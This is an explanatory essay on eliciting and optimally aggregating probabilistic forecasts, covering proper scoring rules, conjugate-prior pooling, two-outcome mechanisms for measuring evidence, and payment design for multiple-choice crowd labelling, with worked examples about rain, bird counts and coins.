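# Yiling Chen, Rafael Frongillo, Ian Kash and Chien-Ju Ho on eliciting forecasts that can be combined optimally

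## Why a truthful forecast is not enough to combine forecasts

Information elicitation is the study of how to question and pay people so that they do best by reporting what they believe. When more than one person is questioned, there is also the problem of aggregation, which is how to combine their reports into a single forecast. In *Elicitation for Aggregation*, Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2015) introduce both problems with an example about the weather. Alice wants to know the probability of rain tomorrow. Bob tells her 80% and Carol tells her 10%. Alice should stay close to Bob's figure if he spent the day studying radar images while Carol glanced out of the window, and close to Carol's if their roles were reversed. Even if both people are honest, Alice can't tell from the two percentages which of these cases she is in.

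Alice could average the forecasts, which gives 45%. In *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, a survey from June 2024, Frongillo and Waggoner warn that averaging can be arbitrarily worse than picking one of the forecasters at random, and that nobody can generally prove anything useful about combining forecasts without some restriction on how the forecasters' evidence is related. So a theory of aggregation has to start with a model of where the beliefs came from.

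Frongillo and Chen were at Harvard and Kash was at Microsoft Research when they presented their model at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They work out when one can tell from a forecast alone how much evidence the forecaster has. For cases where one can't, such as forecasts of rain, they add a second question. In *Eliciting Categorical Data for Optimal Aggregation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2016, Ho, Frongillo and Chen study questions with one correct label. They design the multiple-choice answers that people pick from and test the design on paid crowd workers.

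### Where the forecasts come from

In both papers, a principal (Alice) asks the questions, pays for the answers and combines them. The agents (Bob and Carol) hold private evidence and answer to maximize their expected payment. Each agent's evidence is a set of samples, meaning independent observations that bear on the question. The principal does not know how many samples any agent has.

The model of Frongillo and colleagues has a hidden parameter θ, which in the weather example would be the true chance of rain under tomorrow's conditions. All agents share a prior distribution p(θ) over its possible values and know the distribution p(x|θ) of samples given θ. An agent who has seen some samples applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior probability of each θ by the probability of his samples under that θ, then rescaling so that the total is one. He then averages p(x|θ) over this updated belief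 to get his predictive distribution, which gives his probabilities for the next sample.

In the weather example, let a sample be one past day with conditions like today's, with x = 1 if rain followed and x = 0 if it did not. Suppose the prior makes every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the predicted probability of rain after k rainy days out of N is (k + 1)/(N + 2), as if everyone had started with one rainy day and one dry day already on record. If Bob has seen three such days, all rainy, he tells Alice 4/5, or 80%. He tells her the same if he has seen 98 days, 79 of them rainy, because 80/100 is also 80%.

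### Paying for honest answers

A scoring rule is the standard tool for getting Bob to say 80% when he believes 80%. It is a formula S(r, x) that sets his payment based on his report r and the outcome x. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster maximizes his expected score by reporting the distribution he believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives him a lower expected score.

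The logarithmic score, S(p, x) = log p(x), gives the agent the logarithm of the probability he assigned to the outcome that occurred. If Bob believes an event has an 80% chance and reports q, his expected score is 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.8. With natural logarithms, he expects −0.50 from reporting 80%, −0.64 from reporting 95% and −0.59 from reporting 60%. In general, as Frongillo and Waggoner note, an agent's expected loss from misreporting is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between his true belief and his report, which is zero only when the two coincide. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, write the score as a + b log r, where r is the probability reported for the actual outcome and b is positive, so the principal can shift and scale these negative scores to suit her budget without changing which report is best.

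Sometimes the principal only wants an expected value, such as the number of millimetres of rain. For that she can use the quadratic score, S(r, x) = 2rx − r². Write μ for the agent's expected value of x. Then his expected payment is

E[2rx − r²] = 2rμ − r²
= μ² − (r − μ)².

He cannot influence μ², and the other term reduces the total unless r = μ. This holds whatever the shape of his belief. For a yes-or-no event the mean is just the probability, so the same formula applies to Bob, who expects 0.64 from reporting 0.8 and 0.60 from claiming certainty.

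Both formulas contain x, so the principal needs her own outcome to score against. Frongillo and colleagues assume that she will observe another sample, independent of the agents' samples given θ. For rain, she only has to wait a day. For labelling tasks, Ho and colleagues suggest that she ask one more person outside the group, or ask each agent many questions and score only a random few whose answers she can get separately.

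When no outcome will be observed, researchers use peer prediction, which scores agents against each other's reports. Chen and Pennock describe the original version, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. Each agent reports his private signal. The principal, who knows how the agents' signals are correlated, uses that report to forecast another agent's signal and scores the forecast against what the other agent reported. If everyone else is honest, an agent does best by being honest too, but there are also equilibria in which agents lie. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for this setting and found that the evidence on whether they increase truth-telling is limited and generally weak. A principal who can observe the outcome avoids this difficulty because she can pay Bob without using Carol's report.

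Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009) pointed out in *Collective Revelation* that earlier work on peer prediction also implicitly assumed every agent had the same amount of private information, such as one coin flip each. This limitation matters more here. Their mechanism drops that assumption and weights agents by their evidence, but it still scores them against each other, so answering honestly is an agent's best strategy only if the others are honest too.

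Prediction markets use a real outcome, but the traders do the aggregating. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains. A trader who thinks rain is likelier than the price implies will buy, which pushes the price up, and later traders can learn from the new price. Chen and Pennock worry about traders who can trade more than once. Such a trader may bluff by moving the price the wrong way so that others follow, and then profit by correcting them. They also report a case where this does not happen. In a market with two outcomes, a fixed trading order and signals that are independent given the outcome, the only equilibrium has every trader reveal what he knows at the first chance. Frongillo and colleagues avoid the problem more directly by asking each agent without showing him the other reports, which leaves the principal to combine the reports herself.

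### Adding up the evidence

The principal's goal is what both papers call optimal aggregation. She achieves it if she can compute exactly, from the reports alone, the predictive distribution p(x|X), where X is the list of all the agents' samples. This is the forecast she would make if she had seen all the samples herself. It can still be a poor forecast, since the samples may be few or unrepresentative.

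She does not need the list itself if the prior is of a convenient kind. A conjugate prior keeps its mathematical form after each sample, so that updating comes down to changing a few stored numbers, the hyperparameters. In the version that Frongillo and colleagues use, these are a running total ν (possibly with several components) and a count n. Each sample x adds a fixed function of itself, φ(x), to the total and adds one to the count:

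(ν, n) → (ν + φ(x), n + 1).

In the rain example, φ(x) = x, so ν counts rainy days and n counts all days. The prior is (1, 2) and the forecast is ν/n.

Suppose now that the principal has somehow learned the numbers (νᵢ, nᵢ) for every agent i. She cannot just add them, because each agent started from the prior (ν₀, n₀) and it would enter the sum once per agent. So she subtracts the prior from each agent's numbers, adds up the remainders, and puts the prior back once:

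ν = ν₀ + Σ(νᵢ − ν₀)
n = n₀ + Σ(nᵢ − n₀).

Agent i has seen nᵢ − n₀ samples, and this number is the natural measure of his confidence. The sums are correct only because the samples are independent given θ and no two agents count the same sample.

This lets us calculate how far apart Alice's forecasts should be in her two situations. Suppose Carol's 10% comes from eight dry days, which puts her at (1, 10). If Bob's 80% comes from three rainy days, he is at (4, 5), and the pooled numbers are ν = 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 and n = 2 + 3 + 8 = 13, so Alice should say 31%. If his 80% comes from 98 days, he is at (80, 100), and the pooled numbers are 80 and 108, so Alice should say 74%. No formula that takes only "80%" and "10%" as inputs can return both answers.

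The same method works for continuous quantities. Suppose θ is an unknown mean with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and each sample equals θ plus normal noise of variance 1. Here φ(x) = x again, the prior is (0, 1), and an agent's posterior mean, his estimate of θ after seeing his samples, is ν/n. The count n is also the precision of his belief about θ, meaning one divided by its variance. One agent has a single sample and a posterior mean of 2, and another has nine samples and a posterior mean of 1.

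| | Posterior mean | n | ν | n less prior | ν less prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Second agent | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

When the prior is counted once, the pooled mean is (0 + 4 + 10)/(1 + 1 + 9) = 14/11, or 1.27. The plain average of the two estimates is 1.5, which gives too much weight to the agent with one sample. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives 14/12, or 1.17, which is too low because it counts the prior twice.

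This mistake is easy to make. Frongillo and colleagues give the pooled mean for this case as (μ + ΣNᵢμᵢ)/(N + 1), where μ is the prior mean, Nᵢ is the number of samples agent i has seen and N is the total number of samples. The formula is correct if μᵢ is the plain average of agent i's samples, here 4 and 10/9. But their text describes μᵢ as the agent's estimate after mixing in the prior, and with those estimates (2 and 1) the formula gives 1.00 instead of 14/11. Their general rule does not have this problem. The appendix of Goel and colleagues, which works through normal beliefs and shows the subtraction explicitly, also leads to 14/11.

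Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2007) deserve credit for the case of normal distributions. Their paper, *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, designs a betting platform to weight forecasts by their quality. Participants first decide whether to bear the cost of acquiring information. Those who do then report a forecast and choose how much to bet on it, and the size of the bet indicates the forecast's precision. The design also selects for people who can get relatively precise information at low cost. Frongillo and colleagues do not address this selection, but their later pooling rule is more general, because it applies to any family of distributions with a conjugate prior of the form above.

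In the normal example, the variance of an agent's predictive distribution for the next sample is 1.5 if the agent has one sample and 1.1 if it has nine. A principal who elicits the whole distribution, and not only its mean, can therefore work out how many samples the agent has without using the bets. Bob's forecast of rain is a single percentage, with no separate spread from which Alice could infer how much evidence he has.

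## Finding out how much evidence lies behind a forecast

Frongillo and colleagues give a three-step procedure for a principal who will observe one outcome. She first pays each agent for some moments of his forecast, meaning his expected values of x, x² and so on. The first two moments are enough in all their examples. She then works out which hyperparameters (ν, n) would produce a forecast with those moments. Finally, she subtracts the prior from each agent's numbers and pools the rest, as in the previous section. The second step can fail because different states of evidence sometimes produce the same forecast.

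### Counting birds

The procedure works for eBird, a project that collects bird sightings from volunteers. Each volunteer estimates how many birds of some species appear per minute, and eBird would also like to know how long he watched. Suppose the number of birds in a minute follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur at a constant average rate. The conjugate prior for the rate is a Gamma distribution, where ν counts birds and n counts minutes. eBird announces that it will send someone tomorrow to count the birds x in one minute. It asks each volunteer for his expected values r₁ of x and r₂ of x², and pays him

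2r₁x − r₁² + 2r₂x² − r₂².

This is the quadratic score applied twice, so he does best by reporting both values honestly.

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. A volunteer who knew the exact rate would therefore report a variance of μ₁, where μ₁ and μ₂ are his first two moments. Because he doesn't know the rate, he has an extra variance of μ₁/n, which shrinks the longer he watches:

μ₂ − μ₁² = μ₁ + μ₁/n.

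Solving for n gives

n = μ₁/(μ₂ − μ₁² − μ₁), and then ν = nμ₁.

Suppose the prior is ν = 2 and n = 1, and two volunteers send in these reports.

| | Expected x | Expected x² | n | ν | Minutes watched | Birds seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer A | 3 | 12.3 | 10 | 30 | 9 | 28 |
| Volunteer B | 5 | 32.5 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

The pooled rate is (2 + 28 + 8)/(1 + 9 + 1) = 38/11, or about 3.45 birds per minute. The plain average of the two forecasts is higher, at 4, because it gives B's single minute as much weight as A's nine.

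Both the conference paper and its full version print the formula for n with two plus signs that should be minus signs. With plus signs, A's n would be 0.12, which is less than the prior's 1 and would mean that A had watched for a negative amount of time. The expressions for μ₁ and μ₂ just before the formula are correct, and they lead to the minus signs.

eBird could instead elicit each volunteer's full distribution. Frongillo and colleagues prefer moments in case the counts aren't really Poisson. eBird will then still have each volunteer's honest mean and variance, which it can use for some approximate way of pooling.

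### What one outcome can reveal

Frongillo and colleagues show in their Lemma 1 that anything a principal with one outcome can learn from an agent who maximizes his expected payment is a function of his predictive distribution. This holds even if she asks for his belief about θ, which contains both ν and n. She never observes θ, but she could update the prior on her own outcome x, draw a random value of θ from the result, and score the agent's belief against that value. She would still learn nothing beyond what his predictive distribution would tell her.

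The reason is that the agent's expected payment for each answer is an average over x, weighted by his probabilities for x, whatever answers she allows and whatever she pays for them. Two agents with the same predictive distribution therefore rank all the answers the same way, no matter how much their evidence differs. The scheme with a random θ works only when she could have computed the agent's belief about θ from his forecast.

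Their Theorem 2 gives the condition under which a forecast is enough. Two states of evidence are equivalent if their forecasts match now and would still match after any further samples. A mechanism with one outcome can achieve optimal aggregation if and only if any two states that agents can reach from the prior are equivalent whenever they give the same forecast.

Suppose first that the condition holds. Alice, the principal, elicits the forecasts with any strictly proper scoring rule, and for each agent she picks some reachable state that would produce his forecast. Even if she picks the wrong one, the pooled forecast is still right. With two agents, the pooled evidence is Bob's state plus Carol's samples. The state Alice picked for Bob gives the same forecast as his true state, so the two are equivalent, and they still give the same forecast after she adds the samples she picked for Carol.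 She could therefore swap in Bob's true state without changing the pooled forecast, and then Carol's true samples by the same argument. Induction extends the result to any number of agents.

Suppose the condition fails, so that two reachable states give the same forecast but are not equivalent. Then their forecasts would differ after some list of further samples. Suppose Carol holds those samples and Bob is in one of the two states. By Lemma 1, Alice learns the same thing from Bob in either state, and Carol's report doesn't change either. But the correct pooled forecast differs between the two cases, so no rule for combining the reports can be right in both.

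The condition is easiest to satisfy when each state leads to a different forecast (Corollary 3 in the paper). Bird counts meet this requirement because the formula above recovers ν and n from two moments. The normal example in the previous section meets it too. The theorem's condition is slightly weaker, because some differences in evidence don't matter. For example, if everyone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, a person who has seen ten flips knows no more than a person who has seen one.

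Frongillo and colleagues also treat a case the theorem doesn't quite cover, in which the principal estimates how many raffle tickets a fair has sold by asking people about the ticket numbers they have seen. Here ν is the highest number so far rather than a running total, so she pools the νs by taking their maximum. Two moments still determine ν and n.

### A coin of unknown bias

A coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. As with rain, this prior counts as one head and one tail already seen. Carol has seen 19 heads and 1 tail, so she puts the chance of heads at 20/22, or 90.9%. Bob says 50%. He may have seen no flips, or 1,000 flips, half of them heads. If he has seen none, the pooled chance of heads is Carol's 0.909. If he has seen 1,000, it is (1 + 19 + 500)/(2 + 20 + 1,000), or 0.509.

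Asking for more moments doesn't help, because x is 0 or 1. Then x² = x, and every moment equals the probability of heads.

Seeing the next flip land heads would raise Bob's forecast from 50% to 66.7% if he has seen no flips, but only to 50.05% if he has seen 1,000 flips split evenly between heads and tails. So Alice could tell how much evidence he has if she knew how much one more flip would change his forecast.

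She can find this out if she will observe two outcomes of her own. In the mechanism of Theorem 4, she asks each agent for his distribution p for the first outcome and for the probability b that the two outcomes will match. She pays him

log p(x₁) + 2bm − b²,

where m is 1 if the outcomes match and 0 if they don't. The first term is the logarithmic score and the rest is the quadratic score for a yes-or-no event, so he does best by answering both questions honestly. Other strictly proper scores would work just as well.

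The mechanism also covers questions with more than two possible outcomes. The conjugate prior is then a Dirichlet distribution, whose hyperparameters are a count αᵢ for each outcome i, including the prior's contribution. With n as the total of the counts, the agent gives outcome i a probability of pᵢ = αᵢ/n. If the first outcome turned out to be i, he would add one to its count, and his probability of seeing i again would be (αᵢ + 1)/(n + 1). Averaging over the possible first outcomes gives

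b = Σ pᵢ(npᵢ + 1)/(n + 1) = (n‖p‖² + 1)/(n + 1),

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. Solving for n gives

n = (1 − b)/(b − ‖p‖²).

Frongillo and colleagues derive the same formula from the variance of θ, although their proof has another misprinted sign just before the end. Once the principal has n, she can compute the counts αᵢ = npᵢ, subtract the prior from them, and pool the results.

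Bob's answer to the second question is 0.667 if he has seen no flips and 0.5005 if he has seen 1,000. Carol's is 0.842. In the rain example, an 80% forecast has b = 0.733 if it is based on three days and b = 0.683 if it is based on 98, so Alice can use b to decide between the previous section's 31% and 74%.

Some peer-prediction mechanisms, including Prelec's 2004 Bayesian truth serum, also ask two questions. But Frongillo and colleagues point out that the second question in these mechanisms is not meant to reveal how many samples an agent has.

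The two outcomes must share the same θ, as two flips of the same coin do. To get a second outcome for a forecast of rain tomorrow, Alice would have to wait for another day with similar conditions, and someone would have to judge which days are alike. For an election, there may be no second outcome.

### How precise the answers must be

The paper does not examine how precisely people would have to answer, but calculations with its formula suggest that the required precision is a serious problem. If p is 50%, an answer of b = 50.05% implies n = 999, and an answer of b = 50.5% implies n = 99. The chance of heads is 50.9% when the first answer is pooled with Carol's evidence and 57.6% when the second is. In general, a small error in b changes n by (n + 1)²/(1 − ‖p‖²) times as much, so the method is least reliable for the agents who have the most evidence.

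Even rounding to whole percentages can cause large errors. Carol's answers of 90.9% and 84.2% become 91% and 84%, which raises her n from 22 to 42. If Bob has seen 98 days of weather, his 68.3% becomes 68%, which is exactly ‖p‖² for his forecast of 80%. The formula then divides by zero, and his evidence appears to be unlimited.

The payments give agents little reason to be careful. An agent who believes that b is 50.05% and reports 50.5% lowers his expected score by about 0.00002, while the second question is worth about 0.25 to him. Alice can multiply the payments, but her costs rise by the same factor.

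People may also misunderstand the question. Someone who thinks that heads has a 50% chance might multiply the probabilities and say that two flips have a 50% chance of matching. That answer is right only if he is certain of the coin's bias, so a beginner who made this mistake would appear certain and get all the weight.

Bird counts have a milder version of the same weakness. If volunteer A reports 12.6 instead of 12.3 as the expected value of x², the n inferred for A falls from 10 to 5.

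### Two conjectures

Frongillo and colleagues end with two conjectures about exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes the normal, the Poisson and the Bernoulli (a coin flip). These distributions have the form p(x|θ) = exp(⟨φ(x), θ⟩ − g(θ)), where g(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one, and they have conjugate priors of the kind used here.

According to the first conjecture, if φ has no redundant components, one outcome is enough exactly when the number of possible outcomes is greater than the number of components of φ plus one. One coin flip is therefore not enough, since it has two possible outcomes and φ has one component, but one bird count is, since it has infinitely many possible values. The matching question also fits the pattern, because if Alice treats a pair of flips as a single outcome, there are four possible outcomes and still only one component.

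Frongillo and colleagues argue for one half of this in an appendix to the full version. When the number of outcomes is no greater than the conjecture requires, the expected value of φ determines the whole forecast. Diaconis and Ylvisaker proved in 1979 that this expected value is ν/n, so an agent with twice the ν and twice the n makes the same forecast. Frongillo and colleagues only sketch an argument for the other half. If n grows while ν/n stays fixed, the forecast approaches a limit. It would be enough to show that the forecast always gets closer to that limit, since it could then never repeat.

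The second conjecture is that the matching question generalizes to every exponential family. The principal would ask for the expected values of φ(x₁) and of the product φ(x₁)φ(x₂)ᵀ. From these she can compute the variance of the agent's belief about the mean of φ. It seems natural that this variance falls as n rises, but they don't prove it always does. A limited search turned up no later proof or refutation of either conjecture.

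### Later uses of a second outcome

The coin result partly inspired *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017), a more general study of what a principal can elicit when her score depends on several independent outcomes. The variance is the simplest example. No score based on one outcome makes the true variance the best single report, so the principal usually asks for two moments and computes the variance from them. With two outcomes y₁ and y₂, she can ask for the variance directly and score the report against ½(y₁ − y₂)², which equals the variance on average.

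Observing more outcomes can greatly reduce how many numbers a principal needs from an agent. To learn ‖p‖² from one outcome, she needs as many numbers as it takes to describe his whole distribution p, but with two outcomes she needs only the probability that they match. Some smooth functions of a distribution still can't be elicited with a single number, however many outcomes she observes.

Casalaina-Martin and colleagues use the matching question differently in their 2015 paper. They treat the two outcomes as independent draws from the distribution p, so the probability of a match is ‖p‖². An agent who is unsure of θ assigns a match a higher probability, because he can learn about the second outcome from the first. Theorem 4 uses the excess over ‖p‖² to measure his evidence.

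Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, cites the 2017 paper and applies the principle to contracts for testing a new technology. The developer knows the average benefit but may not know how much results vary. The contract must give developers of ineffective technologies no expected profit, and it must be admissible, meaning that no other valid contract pays at least as much in every case and more in some. For nonnegative results with a finite mean, Ramdas proves that two independent observations are enough for such a contract to make the true mean the unique best report, but one is not. One would be enough without these two requirements.

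Researchers in machine learning have used the same excess of matches to measure what a model does not know. A model may predict heads with 50% probability because a coin is fair, or because it can't tell coins biased toward heads from coins biased toward tails. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on two independent answers to each question and let it see one while it predicts the other. If seeing the first answer changes the prediction, the model didn't already know the true distribution. For each possible answer y they compute

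p(y)(p(y|y) − p(y)),

where p(y|y) is the predicted probability of y after seeing y once. Added up over all answers, this is b − ‖p‖², the denominator in the formula for n. They cite neither the 2015 paper nor the 2017 one, so this looks like a parallel discovery.

Their result doesn't require a conjugate prior. If the model's predictions of pairs are right on average over the inputs it treats alike, the quantity above equals the variance of the true probabilities among those inputs. But this is a variance, not a number of samples, so Alice couldn't use it to work out how to pool two forecasts.

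Johnson and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 small images, each labeled by more than 50 people. Their best model had a calibration error of 0.009 for its variance estimates, against 0.039 for the best competing method, an ensemble that measures uncertainty by how much its eight networks disagree. When the researchers scrambled part of each image and added classes, the ensemble's actual squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimate stayed at 0.014. The paired model's estimate rose from 0.054 to 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150. The method was less reliable on a language task about the digits of π, where a measure of confidence that should never exceed 1 sometimes came out at 10,000 or more, mostly on malformed answers.

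Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend this work from two labels per item to k. Their example is a model that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. If all such scans are truly ambiguous, two doctors will agree half the time. If the scans are a mixture of clear cases that the model can't tell apart, the doctors will always agree. More labels per item reveal more about the mixture, but the data required can grow as the number of possible labels raised to the power k. They also note that some outcomes, such as a patient's later health, occur only once, which is the problem Alice has with tomorrow's rain.

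*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies pairs to the prediction of continuous quantities, where the correlation a model predicts between two answers measures its epistemic uncertainty. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) work out how many pairs are needed to check a model's variance estimates for yes-or-no labels. They add a little random noise to the model's outputs, then use the noisy outputs to predict the first label and the product of the two labels, which for a coin are the quantities in the second conjecture. The error of their check falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and they prove that no method can do much better.

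That rate makes large amounts of knowledge hard to verify. Bob can calculate his 50.05% from his own record of 1,000 flips, but measuring a match rate that close to 50% from data, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, takes about a million pairs.

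## Combining beliefs about one correct label and choosing the answer options

Principals often ask crowds questions that have one correct answer, such as whether a blurred photograph shows carpet or granite. For these questions, Ho and colleagues use a model in which the principal can combine people's beliefs without finding out how much evidence each person has.

There are k possible labels, exactly one of which is correct, and everyone knows the prior probability of each. An agent's evidence is again some number of independent samples, but each sample now shows a label, which may be wrong. With probability 1 − ε it shows the correct label, and with probability ε, which everyone knows, it shows a label drawn at random from all k. A sample therefore shows the correct label with probability α = 1 − ε + ε/k and each other label with probability β = ε/k.

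By Bayes' rule, each carpet sample multiplies an agent's odds of carpet against granite by α/β, and each granite sample divides them by the same factor. So

odds = prior odds × (α/β)^(carpet samples − granite samples).

An agent with three carpet samples and one granite sample has the same belief as an agent with only two carpet samples. The principal can't tell them apart, but she can solve the equation for the difference between an agent's carpet and granite counts. Lemma 1 generalizes this to k labels: an agent's belief determines the differences between his counts for all of them. Theorem 2 follows quickly, because the principal can convert each agent's belief into differences, add them up, and convert the totals back into the belief she would have if she had seen every sample.

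Suppose k = 2 and ε = 0.4, so a sample is right 80% of the time and α/β = 4. The prior is even, and three agents report these beliefs.

| | Probability of carpet | Odds of carpet | Lead of carpet over granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.80 | 4 to 1 | +1 |
| Second agent | 0.941 | 16 to 1 | +2 |
| Third agent | 0.20 | 1 to 4 | −1 |

The first and third agents' leads cancel out, and the total lead is +2, so the pooled odds are 16 to 1 and the pooled probability of carpet is 0.941. The plain average of the three beliefs is only 0.647.

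If the principal scores agents against a noisy sample of her own, she elicits their predictive distributions rather than their beliefs about the label. An agent who believes the correct label is carpet with probability q predicts a carpet sample with probability ε/k + (1 − ε)q, so in this example a forecast of 68% means that q is 80%.

Once she has the beliefs about the label, she doesn't need ε. She can divide each agent's odds by the prior odds, multiply the results together, and multiply by the prior odds once. This works for any evidence that is independent given the label, including samples of unequal quality. Bordley (1982) had already derived a multiplicative rule of this kind from axioms in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*.

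### The dispute over an open problem

Ho and colleagues say that Theorem 2 resolves an open problem, because the 2015 paper had considered optimal aggregation impossible for categorical data when the principal has only one sample. (Frongillo and Chen co-wrote both papers.) They concede that their setting differs from the earlier one. One NeurIPS reviewer at first called the theorem interesting but very simple. After Ho and colleagues replied that it resolved an open question, the reviewer advised them not to say so. The reviewer found the theorem reasonable but doubted that anyone had posed the question before, and thought that finding the right statement was harder than proving it. Another reviewer, who reported less confidence, accepted the claim.

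The sceptical reviewer has the better case, because the 2015 impossibility concerns a different unknown. In that setting, the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, so Bob's 1,000 evenly split flips should lower Carol's high forecast. The label model corresponds to a coin that everyone knows lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. An even split is equally likely under either bias, so it shouldn't change Carol's belief, however many flips Bob has seen. The 2016 paper doesn't help Alice with a coin whose bias could be anything, and she still needs two flips of her own.

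The 2015 theorem already covers the label model. It requires that any two states of evidence that give the same forecast still do so after the same samples are added to each. In the label model, two such states have the same differences between label counts, and further samples change those differences equally. The prior also has the form that Frongillo and colleagues assume, since an agent can update by adding one to the count of the label he sees. The label model does not contradict their conjecture that one coin flip is never enough, because the conjecture concerns families in which θ varies continuously, and here θ takes only k values.

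Alice's forecasts of rain could fit either model. If the samples are past days with similar weather, she is estimating an unknown chance and has to know how many days each forecast is based on. If the label is instead tomorrow's actual weather and the samples are signs of it, such as radar images, she can multiply the odds. With an even prior, Bob's 80% and Carol's 10% are odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 9, which multiply to 4 to 9, or 31%. (This matches the earlier answer for Bob's three rainy days only by coincidence.) Alice doesn't need to ask how long Bob studied the radar, because his 80% already includes whatever he learned about tomorrow.

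### Paying for multiple-choice answers

A principal who can elicit exact probabilities should do so. But Ho and colleagues point out that people may be unable to tell 92% from 93%, and in practice the principal often has to offer a few options instead. Each option stands for a region of beliefs, and she wants agents to pick the option whose region contains their belief.

With two options, she only has to choose two payments. Suppose that she pays a for answering "carpet" when the photograph shows carpet, b for answering "granite" when it shows granite, and nothing for a wrong answer. An agent who gives carpet a probability of q expects aq from the first answer and b(1 − q) from the second. He should switch where these are equal, at

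q = b/(a + b).

If both correct answers pay the same, agents do best to answer "carpet" when they think it is more than 50% likely. Paying 2 cents for a correct "carpet" and 8 cents for a correct "granite" raises this threshold to 80%, where both answers have an expected payment of 1.6 cents. Agents then in effect report whether they think carpet is more than 80% likely. An agent who thinks it is 90% likely expects 1.8 cents from "carpet" and 0.8 cents from "granite", while one who thinks it is 63% likely expects 1.26 cents and 2.96 cents.

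These payments rely on the principal learning the correct label. If she scores against another noisy opinion instead, she has to change the probability at which the payments make an agent switch answers. With samples that are right 70% of the time, an agent who is 80% sure of carpet expects a carpet sample with probability 62%, so the payments should be in the ratio 38 to 62.

With three labels, the possible beliefs form a triangle, with a corner for certainty about each label. The expected payment for an option is a linear function of the agent's belief, so its graph is a plane above the triangle. The agent chooses the option whose plane is highest at his belief. These choices divide the triangle into regions with straight edges, and the division is always a power diagram.

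To draw a power diagram, one gives each option r a point s_r, called its site, and a number w_r, called its weight. A belief p belongs to the option with the smallest value of

‖p − s_r‖² − w_r = ‖p‖² − (2s_r·p − ‖s_r‖² + w_r).

If all the weights are equal, each belief belongs to the nearest site. Raising an option's weight enlarges its region.

On the right-hand side, ‖p‖² is the same for every option, so the agent's region is the one with the largest bracket. The bracket is linear in p and equals his expected payment if the principal pays 2s_r(x) − ‖s_r‖² + w_r for option r when the outcome is x. So for any power diagram, she can choose payments that make it optimal for him to report his region truthfully. Conversely, any payment rule S(r, x) gives a power diagram with sites s_r(x) = S(r, x)/2 and weights w_r = ‖s_r‖². Frongillo and Kash (2012) give essentially this proof in *General Truthfulness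 Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, and credit Lambert and Shoham (2009) with the original result for probabilities.

*Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2018) uses tomorrow's weather as an example. If the principal pays 1 for correctly naming sun, rain or snow, people name the outcome they think is most likely. This divides the triangle of possible beliefs into three regions, one for each answer, that meet at its centre. The regions form a power diagram whose sites can be the triangle's corners, with equal weights.

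Some reasonable-looking options don't work. Suppose that the principal offers these:

- Snow is at least 50% likely.
- Snow is less than 50% likely, and sun is likelier than rain.
- Snow is less than 50% likely, and rain is likelier than sun.

All three regions are convex polygons, but their boundaries form a T, which Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, note can't be part of a power diagram. Along the bar of the T, where snow is 50% likely, the snow option must tie with the sun option on one half and with the rain option on the other. Because expected payments are linear, options that tie on part of a line tie along all of it, so all three options tie along the whole bar. The sun and rain options must also tie along the stem, where sun and rain are equally likely. Linear functions that agree on two different lines agree everywhere, so agents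 would never have a reason to choose one of these two options over the other.

The principal can avoid this by asking everyone two questions, one about snow and one about sun versus rain, and paying for each separately. For less obvious cases, Borgwardt and Frongillo give a linear program that tests whether a set of regions is a power diagram. If it is, the program finds sites and weights, which the principal can use to calculate the payments.

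Ho and colleagues focus on two kinds of power diagram. In a threshold partition, an agent compares the probability of a label with fixed cut-offs. For example, the principal might pay 1 for a correct label, nothing for a wrong one and 0.6 for skipping the question. Agents would then skip unless they were more than 60% sure of some label. Shah and Zhou used such thresholds in their 2015 crowdsourcing mechanism, but chose them in advance and then took a majority vote.

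In a shadow partition, the agent picks the label r whose probability exceeds its reference value p*(r) by the most. The principal can arrange this by paying 1 for a correct answer and subtracting p*(r) whether or not the answer is correct. If the reference is the prior, agents pick the label whose probability has risen most. The name comes from the Shadowing Method, a peer-prediction mechanism by Witkowski and Parkes.

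Frongillo and Witkowski compare that method with another, the 1/p mechanism, which pays 1/p*(r) for a correct answer. With a reference of 80% carpet and 20% granite, it pays 1.25 and 5, the same ratio as 2 cents to 8. With two labels, the agent switches answers at the same point under both methods, but with three the methods can disagree. Suppose the prior is 60% for label A, 30% for B and 10% for C, and α/β = 1.5. An agent who has seen A three times and C four times gives them probabilities of 71.5% and 17.9%. A's probability has risen by more percentage points, so a shadow partition based on the prior elicits the answer A. C's has grown by the larger factor, so the 1/p payments elicit C if the principal scores against the correct label. In the label model, the label whose probability has grown by the largest factor is always the one the agent has seen most often.

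### Where to put the threshold

In the case of two labels and two options, where every agent has the same number of samples, Ho and colleagues prove that a threshold of 1/2 is optimal if there is only one agent. The agent's best guess is the one the principal would make if she had his samples, so no other question can lead her to a better guess.

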